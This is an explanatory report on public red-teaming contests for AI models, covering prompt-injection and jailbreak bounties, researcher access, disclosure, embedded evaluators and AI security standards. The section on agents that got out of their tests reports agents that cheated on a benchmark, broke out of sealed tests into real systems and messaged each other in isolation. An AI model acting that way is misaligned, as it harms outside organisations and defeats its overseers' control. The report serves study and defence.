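In both contests, attackers' success rates were at most weakly related to models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation in the 2026 contest was −0.31, so higher-scoring models tended to be slightly harder to fool, but with only 13 models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA, but attackers succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against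 Kimi.

The developer seems to matter more. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3 per cent for Haiku, the smallest model, to 1.0 for Sonnet and 0.5 for Opus. In the later tests with recycled attacks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16 per cent. These results suggest that training models to resist attack makes them more secure, and that general ability alone does not.

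### Later rounds and how quickly attacks age

Dziemian announced that Gray Swan would update the benchmark every quarter through new contests. At least one further round took place, in the first quarter of 2026, with 28 new scenarios. The published results come from Anthropic, one of the partners, which reports them in its documentation for new models. The partners selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic then measured how often an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed:

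| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra filters and its rivals' models as the public gets them, so filters don't explain its lead. The ranking still warrants caution because Anthropic published it itself and nobody devised the attacks specifically against Opus 5. Gray Swan also gave developers the successful attacks on their own models after the earlier contest so that they could train against them. A model trained this way may resist similar attacks better than new kinds of attack.

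In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) takes the figures as a sign of real progress in specific cases, but considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general. A reader objected that the paper he cited for the second claim was about jailbreaks and didn't prove that prompt injection is unavoidable.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much the choice of measure matters. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, after practising on earlier models. These are the results for models that could reason before acting, with no extra filters:

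| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |

The success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of vulnerable scenarios fell by less than half. When Anthropic added probes that check incoming material for hidden instructions, the attacker succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5. A company with one valuable agent probably cares more about the number of vulnerable scenarios, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

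The older ART benchmark shows how fast a collection of attacks loses its value. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within a hundred. Later in 2026, when the attacks were little more than a year old, Anthropic stopped reporting ART because several releases in a row had scored almost perfectly. The models may have become more secure in general, or only better at resisting attacks from that period, and a fixed benchmark can't show which.

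Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bounty that included Claude Sonnet 5, with 11 new scenarios and hidden model names. It followed a similar bounty for Opus 4.8. Participants could submit only one successful attack per model per scenario. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it was still setting up the equivalent bounty, so customers had the model before the bounty's results. As of 1 December 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed no results from a further quarterly contest.

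The Japanese research institute NICT and the American non-profit MITRE plan to hold another contest on 16 and 17 December 2026. Teams of two to four will have 24 hours to attack email agents in an isolated environment, trying to make them misbehave or reveal protected information. The contest will start and finish at George Mason University in Virginia. NICT plans to use the results to study how well defences work in practice, according to Security NEXT's *NICTとMITRE、AIエージェントの脆弱性探索競技を12月に開催* (2026).

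### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Gray Swan's 2026 contest tested models with their outer filters switched off. Anthropic has also invited people to attack its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that check users' messages and Claude's answers, and block material about subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of what to allow and forbid (the "constitution"), had a language model generate examples from it, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

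The company defined failure fairly precisely. It gave attackers a fixed set of forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic has reported three main tests:

| Test | Questions | Estimated hours of attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bounty, 2024 | 10 | Over 3,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 8 | About 3,700 | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
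| Later version, reported January 2026 | 8 | About 1,700 | No universal jailbreak |

In the closed bounty, 183 people attacked a prototype over two months for rewards of up to $15,000. The prototype withstood the attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power for everyday use. Anthropic then built a lighter version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Compared with an unprotected model, it refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests and needed about 24 per cent more computation.

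Anthropic opened the lighter version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, and 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them finished the challenge. One had a universal jailbreak, another came close to one, and the other two used several methods. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The lighter version was practical but failed in about a week, whereas the defence that had survived was too restrictive to sell. Readers would have overestimated the lighter version if Anthropic had published only the first result.

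Anthropic's next version classifies the whole exchange. The earlier output filter checked Claude's answer without the question, so an answer in disguised terms could look innocent. To save computation, a lightweight check based on Claude's internal signals screens all the traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more demanding classifier. Anthropic reported that this system refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Attackers found one serious weakness but no method that drew full answers to all eight questions. This is a good result for a usable system, though attackers spent less than half as many hours on it as the public had spent on the version that failed.

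OpenAI has offered similar bounties. In July 2025 it invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT's agent, and promised $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer all ten questions on biological and chemical risks. A team that needed several methods to get all ten answers could win $10,000. OpenAI repeated the offer for GPT-5. In August 2025 it also put up $500,000 for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download and inspect. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security unless the company also publishes how many people tried and for how long, as Anthropic did for its public demonstration.

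### What a contest establishes

Successful attacks set a lower bound on how vulnerable a system is. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, but the other 24 may also be vulnerable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes this point about a public challenge in which an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts. He thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a cleverer method might get through.

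A contest also ranks systems, but the ranking holds only under that contest's rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly when operating a computer through the screen, where 16.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9 per cent when it called tools directly. Averaged across all models, however, attacks succeeded more often in tool use. A hospital choosing an email assistant should therefore look at results for the scenarios closest to its own rather than the overall ranking. Those results may be hard to find, since VentureBeat describes Anthropic as unusual in reporting prompt injection separately for each kind of environment.

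The collected attacks are useful for later tests, at least for a while. After the 2026 contest, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI, received all the data. The organisers published the scenarios, the judging system and 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model. They held back most of the rest to keep attackers from using it and developers from training on the test. But this also keeps independent researchers from checking most of the successful attacks, whereas anyone could read the attacks on AES candidates.

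These contests don't give a model the kind of record that Rijndael had when NIST chose it. They last weeks, the attackers can't inspect the models, and the companies release new versions before anyone has studied the old ones for long. The organisers also don't set an attack success rate above which a model fails.

### Publicity or assurance

Michael Feffer and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that people use "red-teaming" to describe very different exercises, with no agreement on what to test or how to report it. They warned that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them safer. They were criticising red-teaming in general, but the criticism could easily apply to public contests with sponsors and leaderboards.

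Some contests look like marketing. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents the security company's $100,000 competition as an online game for anyone who can type, meant to show players what manipulating an agent is like. Dziemian's account of the 2026 contest ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Gray Swan's products. A host benefits commercially if every model proves vulnerable, a developer benefits if its model ranks first, and either can choose which results to emphasise.

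CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* effectively gives the organisers' case for contests, which is that they bring in people who invent new attacks and adapt them to each target, as a fixed test can't. CAISI adds that the large differences between models can help customers judge the risks of each one, and that it will use the attack data to improve its measurements. CAISI helped with the analysis, so it isn't a neutral judge of the contest's value, but it doesn't claim that a good score makes an agent safe.

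The published results support much of this reply. The sponsors paid for contests in which all their own models failed, and Anthropic published a defeat of its classifiers that it could have kept secret by testing them privately. These contests have produced better evidence about models than the developers' own fixed tests, and may have pushed developers to improve. But the critics are right about assurance, because a developer can enter a contest without making any security claim that the attackers could refute.

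## What attackers need from AI developers: access, a fixed target, pay and the right to publish

Anyone who wanted to attack an AES candidate could download the specification, run the code on their own computer for as long as they liked, and publish the results without asking permission. Someone who wants to attack a commercial AI model usually needs an account with the developer, who can watch the attack, change the model partway through, or close the account.

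### Access

A researcher using a system through an account sees only what goes in and what comes out. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes it hard to tell which defence worked. When a chatbot refuses a request, a filter may have caught the question, the model itself may have declined, or the website may have cut off the answer. Anyone comparing defences needs to know which, because an attacker who gets round the filter may face no other defence. Rigorous testing also requires the model's internal scores for possible next words, the versions from before and after safety training, and a copy that doesn't change. Developers of closed models rarely provide these.

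Hall and colleagues conclude from the history of computer security that giving outside researchers access to AI systems will make the systems more robust and help people understand their limits. They would like developers to publish threat models so complete that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system is meant to resist it. They don't ask companies to publish every detail, and they acknowledge that practices from computer security don't always suit AI. Unlike a cipher, which is complete without its users' data, a model gets its behaviour from training data that may be private. Publishing only the weights, the numbers that training produces, doesn't fully protect that data because people can sometimes recover it from them. And if a developer reveals the measure it uses to train or filter a model, people will learn to game it, a problem for which Hall and colleagues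 know of no good parallel in security research.

Secrecy also protects filters in a way it doesn't protect ciphers. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's only secret is its key, but a filter that blocks dangerous questions has no key. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test questions privately until one gets through, then use it on the real service, and the developer may have to retrain the filter to stop it. The protection may be small, though, since Nasr and colleagues usually got past MELON, a defence for agents, without using any knowledge of its design.

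Open-weight models, which anyone can download, come closest to a published cipher. Researchers can run and inspect them offline, without an account that the developer could suspend. This is one reason that, in Longpre and colleagues' experience, most attack research in 2024 concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's products. An expert still can't read billions of weights the way Rijndael's reviewers read its specification, and a download often leaves out the training data and the filters the developer uses on its own service.

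Publishing a model's weights creates a risk that publishing a cipher doesn't, because anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Hall and colleagues compare this with encrypted messaging, which security researchers overwhelmingly chose to develop even though criminals use it as well as dissidents and journalists. They admit the parallel is limited, and they cite Sam Marks, who has asked whether biosecurity might be a better guide than computer security, because vulnerabilities in biosecurity are similarly hard to fix.

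This is a good argument for keeping the weights of the most dangerous models closed, but it applies much less to the design of a defence. Competition organisers could require entrants to publish their defences and fit them all to the same open-weight model. The results would carry over only partly to stronger closed models, which may respond differently to the same attack.

### A fixed target

Because the AES candidates barely changed, each month of failed attacks added to the evidence about the same design. But AI companies often change a product as soon as they learn of a problem. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that could get past its protections about half the time. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement, OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within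 one business day. Customers would want such a quick fix, but it meant that OpenAI was no longer selling the version CAISI had attacked.

Some flaws disappear without anyone fixing them. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that a company may retrain a model frequently on new data, or run slightly different versions on many devices, so that neither an attack nor a repair works on all of them. But a deliberate repair may require expensive retraining or make the model worse at ordinary work, and sometimes it isn't feasible. A model can therefore change every few weeks and still keep a reported flaw.

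Version pinning gives attackers a partly fixed target. The developer keeps a dated copy of a model available under its own name, and a program that requests that copy gets the same weights each time. But the developer may still change the filters, the hidden instructions or the software around the model, and may eventually retire the copy. If an attack on a pinned model stops working, the attacker can't be sure why, especially since the model's answers also vary by chance. For a competition, the developer would need to keep a copy of the whole system unchanged and running until the end, while continuing to improve its product separately.

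Many reports of flaws don't identify the target properly. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies, public databases and others. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and where the user was, because local laws differ. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

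When a developer releases a substantially new version of a model, failed attacks on the old one lose most of their value as evidence of security. Suppose 500 people attack version 1 for a month and fail. Testers could replay all their attempts on version 2, but not the adjustments those people would have made after seeing how version 2 responded. A successful attack on version 1 keeps some of its value, because anyone who saved it can try it on version 2 within minutes.

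### Pay and legal protection

Money is the easiest condition to meet, since AI companies already offer large bounties, but the company usually decides what a finding is worth. OpenAI's terms on the bounty platform Bugcrowd let it change a reward at its sole discretion, with a detailed explanation if it downgrades a report. Traditional bounties cover software faults such as failed login checks. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI has added a separate public channel for misuse and for agents that obey hidden instructions.

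Academics often care more about papers than prizes. Hall and colleagues recall that attack papers were once controversial at security conferences but are now common, and that reviewers expect them to teach something beyond the attack, such as a fix. AI researchers can publish such papers too, as Carlini and his co-authors have done since 2017.

Their legal position is weaker. In early 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what attackers have to do, including jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. Under its terms, Midjourney would also pursue users for any money it lost because they had knowingly infringed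 someone's rights.

A company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised computer access, or under the copyright act that SDMI's lawyer cited against Felten's team. Longpre and colleagues gathered from discussions with other researchers that such risks encourage people to study milder attacks, for example on text instead of images. They acknowledge that their sample was skewed because it left out anyone the risk had deterred altogether.

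They proposed that major developers make two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed published rules. Researchers would have to test only the agreed systems, avoid harming users or taking their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. In a dispute, a court could decide afterwards whether the researcher had complied, so the company would not be the sole judge.

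Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. Criminals might pretend to be researchers, so universities or non-profits could vet applicants and take responsibility for misuse of the access they granted. A company could still undermine this scheme by choosing only a few friendly organisations to do the vetting.

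Neither promise covers criminal charges. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't clearly protect someone who gets a model to produce illegal images in order to expose a weakness. At Musser and colleagues' workshop, experts from industry, academia and government saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for AI.

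OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith. Companies have since paid for jailbreaks through their own bounties, which helps people who accept the company's terms. In 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues still described safe harbours as essential.

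Even researchers with no legal worries face a lot of paperwork. One attack may work on models from several companies, and the FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The researcher therefore has to fill in a separate form for each company, with between 7 and 53 fields. Of the 12 reporting systems, only three accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed publication. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that forward reports by subject, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3".

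FLARE-AI, the tool that accompanies the survey, lets a finder complete one form, with as few as six required answers, and choose which developers, databases and agencies should receive it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked with the researchers on the design, and several organisations have agreed to connect their systems. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

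### Publishing an attack on a system in use

When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, nobody relied on it yet, so criminals gained nothing. A jailbreak for a model with millions of users, however, may work from the moment someone posts it until the developer finds a fix. Security researchers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. OpenAI, for example, asks finders not to publicise a vulnerability while it works on a fix.

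Requiring finders to wait for a fix before they publish is reasonable for ordinary software, where a fix normally exists. If the only remedy is to retrain a model, or there is none, the finder could wait indefinitely. A fixed period such as 90 days therefore protects the right to publish better, even though it will sometimes expire while users are still exposed.

People who find a flaw may also not know whom to tell. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats parts of its training data. The finder might inform the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict. Holding the evidence can also be a crime if it includes sexual images of children, even ones generated by a model, so FLARE-AI refers such cases to the proper authorities instead of accepting the reports.

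Contest organisers have tried keeping attacks secret for longer. Gray Swan, for example, withheld most of the attacks from its 2026 contest. Organisers could release withheld attacks after a year or two, when developers have retired most of the models, so that other researchers can check the results and build on them. Some of the attacks might still work on newer models, though.

Organisers can also make the forbidden behaviour harmless. For example, they could tell a model never to explain how to fold a particular paper aeroplane, and attackers would try to get those instructions instead of the recipe for a nerve agent. Anyone could then read the winning answers. But the attacks that produced them might also work on dangerous questions, and the exercise would not test a filter trained to recognise chemistry. Harmless substitutes suit prompt injection better, because an agent that sends a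 worthless file to the wrong address has failed in the same way as one that sends a valuable file.

A competition would reduce the danger further by testing defences before anyone used them. Some danger would remain, because an attack on an unused defence may also work on a commercial model.

### Agents that got out of their tests

Unlike a cipher, an AI agent can act while people are testing it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two cases that came to light in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed, then got into outside organisations' real systems.

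METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". So far, this is only an allegation.

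Both companies were evaluating their own models in closed environments, so these cases don't show that public contests are more dangerous than private tests. But if a developer's own staff couldn't contain an agent, a volunteer with a rented server probably can't either, so organisers have to limit what they hand out. Gray Swan's simulated tools reduce the risk, because an email to an invented address reaches no one. A test of hacking ability, though, needs a more realistic network, and a capable agent may get from there to a real one. For such agents, organisers would have to run every test themselves on isolated machines, much as NIST ran the TrojAI detectors.

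### Embedded evaluators as an alternative

In September 2026, after these incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Later that month, the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

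Apollo Research, one of these evaluators, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally before release, and others depend on how well the company monitors those models. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. A contest on a public website can uncover few of these problems.

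Evaluators already see material that the public doesn't. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the Anthropic risk report it was examining. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary arrangements with American and British government testing institutes, and the British one received non-public tools for attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

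Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its evidence because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October it began giving employee-like access to a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
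|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
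| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the unedited reasoning that models write before answering, and many records from earlier training and tests. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. In return, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can tell the public what OpenAI refused to show it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

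Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

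Critics object mainly to these restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose good partners and may well have kept its White House pledge, but that the arrangement falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

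OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, employees may now hesitate to talk to outside evaluators.

Payment also raises doubts about evaluators' independence. Anthropic is paying its evaluator Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Small teams are another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access but argues that six people can't audit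 a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had nearly 2,000 attackers, but none could see inside the models.

Apollo Research's approach is the closest to a cryptographic contest. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will assess four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. One well-documented attempt would refute that claim. But outsiders may have to take Apollo's word for it if OpenAI redacts the evidence. Rival designers also can't join the search for flaws, as they did in the AES contest. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in development decisions. NIST similarly kept the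 Dual_EC_DRBG generator despite receiving warnings about it.

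## What an AI security standard could specify, and what standards bodies are doing

An embedded evaluator can test a claim about one company's models, but a standard has to cover products from many companies, including some not yet built. The people writing it must therefore decide what all those products should have in common. AES specifies the whole design of a cipher. An AI security standard could specify a defence, the structure of an agent, a way of testing, or the form in which developers report their results.

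### Four things an open process could select

| What the standard fixes | What people submit | What refutes it | Who chooses | How it is retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence, such as a filter | Code, trained weights and a security claim for a named model | An adaptive attack that beats the claim | An agency's jury, as for AES | On the first confirmed break, or on a fixed expiry date |
| An agent architecture with a checkable guarantee | A specification, working software and an argument that a forbidden action can't happen | One run in which the action happens | An agency's jury | When someone breaks the design; programmers can patch mere bugs |
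| A test method with renewable attacks | A procedure, a scoring program, a first set of attacks and a plan for replacing them | An insecure product that gets a good score | A measurement institute or standards committee | Each attack set expires on schedule; the method goes when good scores stop predicting resistance to new attacks |
| A reporting format | A form and several completed examples | A truthful report that makes an insecure product look secure | A committee that includes buyers | When developers learn to fill it in without revealing anything |

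A competition for filters would most resemble the AES competition, but it is the least likely to succeed, because attackers have broken nearly all the published defences they have seriously studied. Even if a good filter won and every company adopted it, an attack on one copy would work on all of them, because a filter has no secret key that differs between users. A jury could instead standardise the training recipe and let each company train its own filter, though attacks often transfer between similar models.

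An agent architecture is closer to a cipher because ordinary software can enforce its rules, as in CaMeL. Companies could build compatible products around the models they choose. But each guarantee covers only a few kinds of harm, so an agency might need separate competitions for harms such as leaked data and unauthorised payments.

Outsiders can also attack a test method by building a system they know is weak and trying to get it a good score. The sham image classifier that Brown and colleagues built for their bird-and-bicycle contest would have won such a prize. The committee would then choose the method that was hardest to fool and gave similar results in different laboratories. It would have to replace the method's attacks often. Anthropic dropped the ART benchmark when its attacks were little more than a year old, so a set used for three years would probably measure very little by the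 end.

A reporting format would be the easiest part of a standard to agree on. It could require developers to state the exact claim, the version tested, the attackers' access, the number of attempts, the hours the attackers spent and the judge's error rate. An attack success rate of 0.5 per cent would then come with the information needed to interpret it. The format would give attackers a precise claim to refute, though it wouldn't make any product more secure.

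### NIST's work on agents

Standards bodies usually ask the public to comment on a text rather than attack a design. An agency can reasonably disagree with a commenter who says a requirement is too vague, but it has much less room to disagree with an attacker who produces a forged signature. Comments are still useful, and NIST used them to settle the criteria for AES before anyone submitted a cipher. But in most of its current work on AI security, NIST asks only for comments.

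On 8 January, NIST's CAISI published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* explains that the public had 60 days to describe threats to agents, good security practice, and ways to assess an agent's security and to monitor or restrict the environment it works in. CAISI had already run experiments on prompt injection against agents, which it calls hijacking, and concluded that evaluators need to keep expanding their shared tests and anticipate weaknesses that nobody has found yet. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards federation, CAISI wanted the replies to inform how it assesses vulnerabilities and develops measurements. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues later summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information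 Regarding Security Considerations for AI Agents*.

In February NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov lists three priorities: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also took comments until 2 April on a concept paper about how agents should prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. The protocols are probably the priority best suited to public attack. If their developers publish drafts, researchers could look for flaws before companies depend on them, as researchers did with drafts of TLS 1.3.

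The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which NIST launched in July, accepts submissions from anyone who agrees to its rules. NIST (2026) describes it as voluntary testing of models on data that developers can't see, with common measures and scoring. NIST also says it keeps the test data out of every model's training. This resembles the sealed tests in TrojAI. However, the first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none of them involves an attacker. A model could do very well on all three and still follow malicious instructions. NIST could use the same kind of sealed platform to test security, but it would need a rule for what counts as success and people to supply new attacks.

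On 9 November NIST published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December 2026. The draft calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term, and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Despite the new name, the taxonomy is not limited to superhuman systems. It classifies attacks by the type of learning system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it has a separate index of attacks on agents. NIST intends other standards to build on this vocabulary. Competition organisers could also cite index entries in a threat model to show which attacks count.

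A shared vocabulary doesn't show which defences work, though. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that the 2025 edition acknowledged that researchers lacked reliable benchmarks for judging defences and called for better ones. The edition also observed that a good defence must withstand unforeseen attacks, which a benchmark of known attacks can't measure.

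Several other NIST drafts deal with testing or with security around the model:

- The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026.
- The TEVV-Athlon Framework is a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own AI evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives 6 October as the closing date for comments.
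- A draft on the security of AI data centres, which NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* announced, was open until 25 September.
- In a pilot project that began in March 2025, NIST writes "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up the work of standards committees. One of its first two topics is AI testing.

NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have also issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices, on which a task group in NIST's consortium gave feedback, include shutting down the behaviour and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work. An auditor could check whether a company follows the practices, but an attacker couldn't refute them.

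NIST has a taxonomy that could help define the threats, a sealed platform that could run submissions, and long experience of judging ciphers. These projects don't combine them into a contest where people submit AI defences and others try to break them, as NIST did with ciphers for AES.

### European and international standards

European and international bodies also work mainly on texts, and much of the commenting and voting goes through national standards organisations. Around the turn of 2026, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British government code of practice and has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Companies should, for instance, keep track of their models and data, secure their supply chains, test before release and monitor systems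 in use. A company could meet all of these sensible requirements and still sell an agent that follows a hidden instruction.

The EU's AI Act goes further in naming specific attacks. Where appropriate, developers of high-risk systems must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attempts to extract confidential information. The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards, which the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and their cybersecurity standard for AI was still in draft at the end of 2025. Once the Commission formally accepts such a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. If the standard contained a weak test, developers whose insecure products passed it would also benefit from this presumption.

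In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, and in 2025 it had reached the draft stage at which national bodies vote. ISO/IEC 24029-2, also from 2023, is closer to something attackers could test, because it describes how to assess neural networks' robustness with mathematical methods. Like the biometric standard ISO/IEC 30107, it leaves users to decide what result is good enough.

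### Where standards rank among the field's priorities

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July, used experts' scores to rank projects that could improve AI security. They listed "Establish AI security standards" seventh for cost-effectiveness and left it out of the ten most important. The ranking came from several steps:

1. Five people gave scoping interviews, out of 30 invited, and the researchers drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
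2. Fourteen experts at a workshop added to the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. The researchers counted existing efforts of the same kind.

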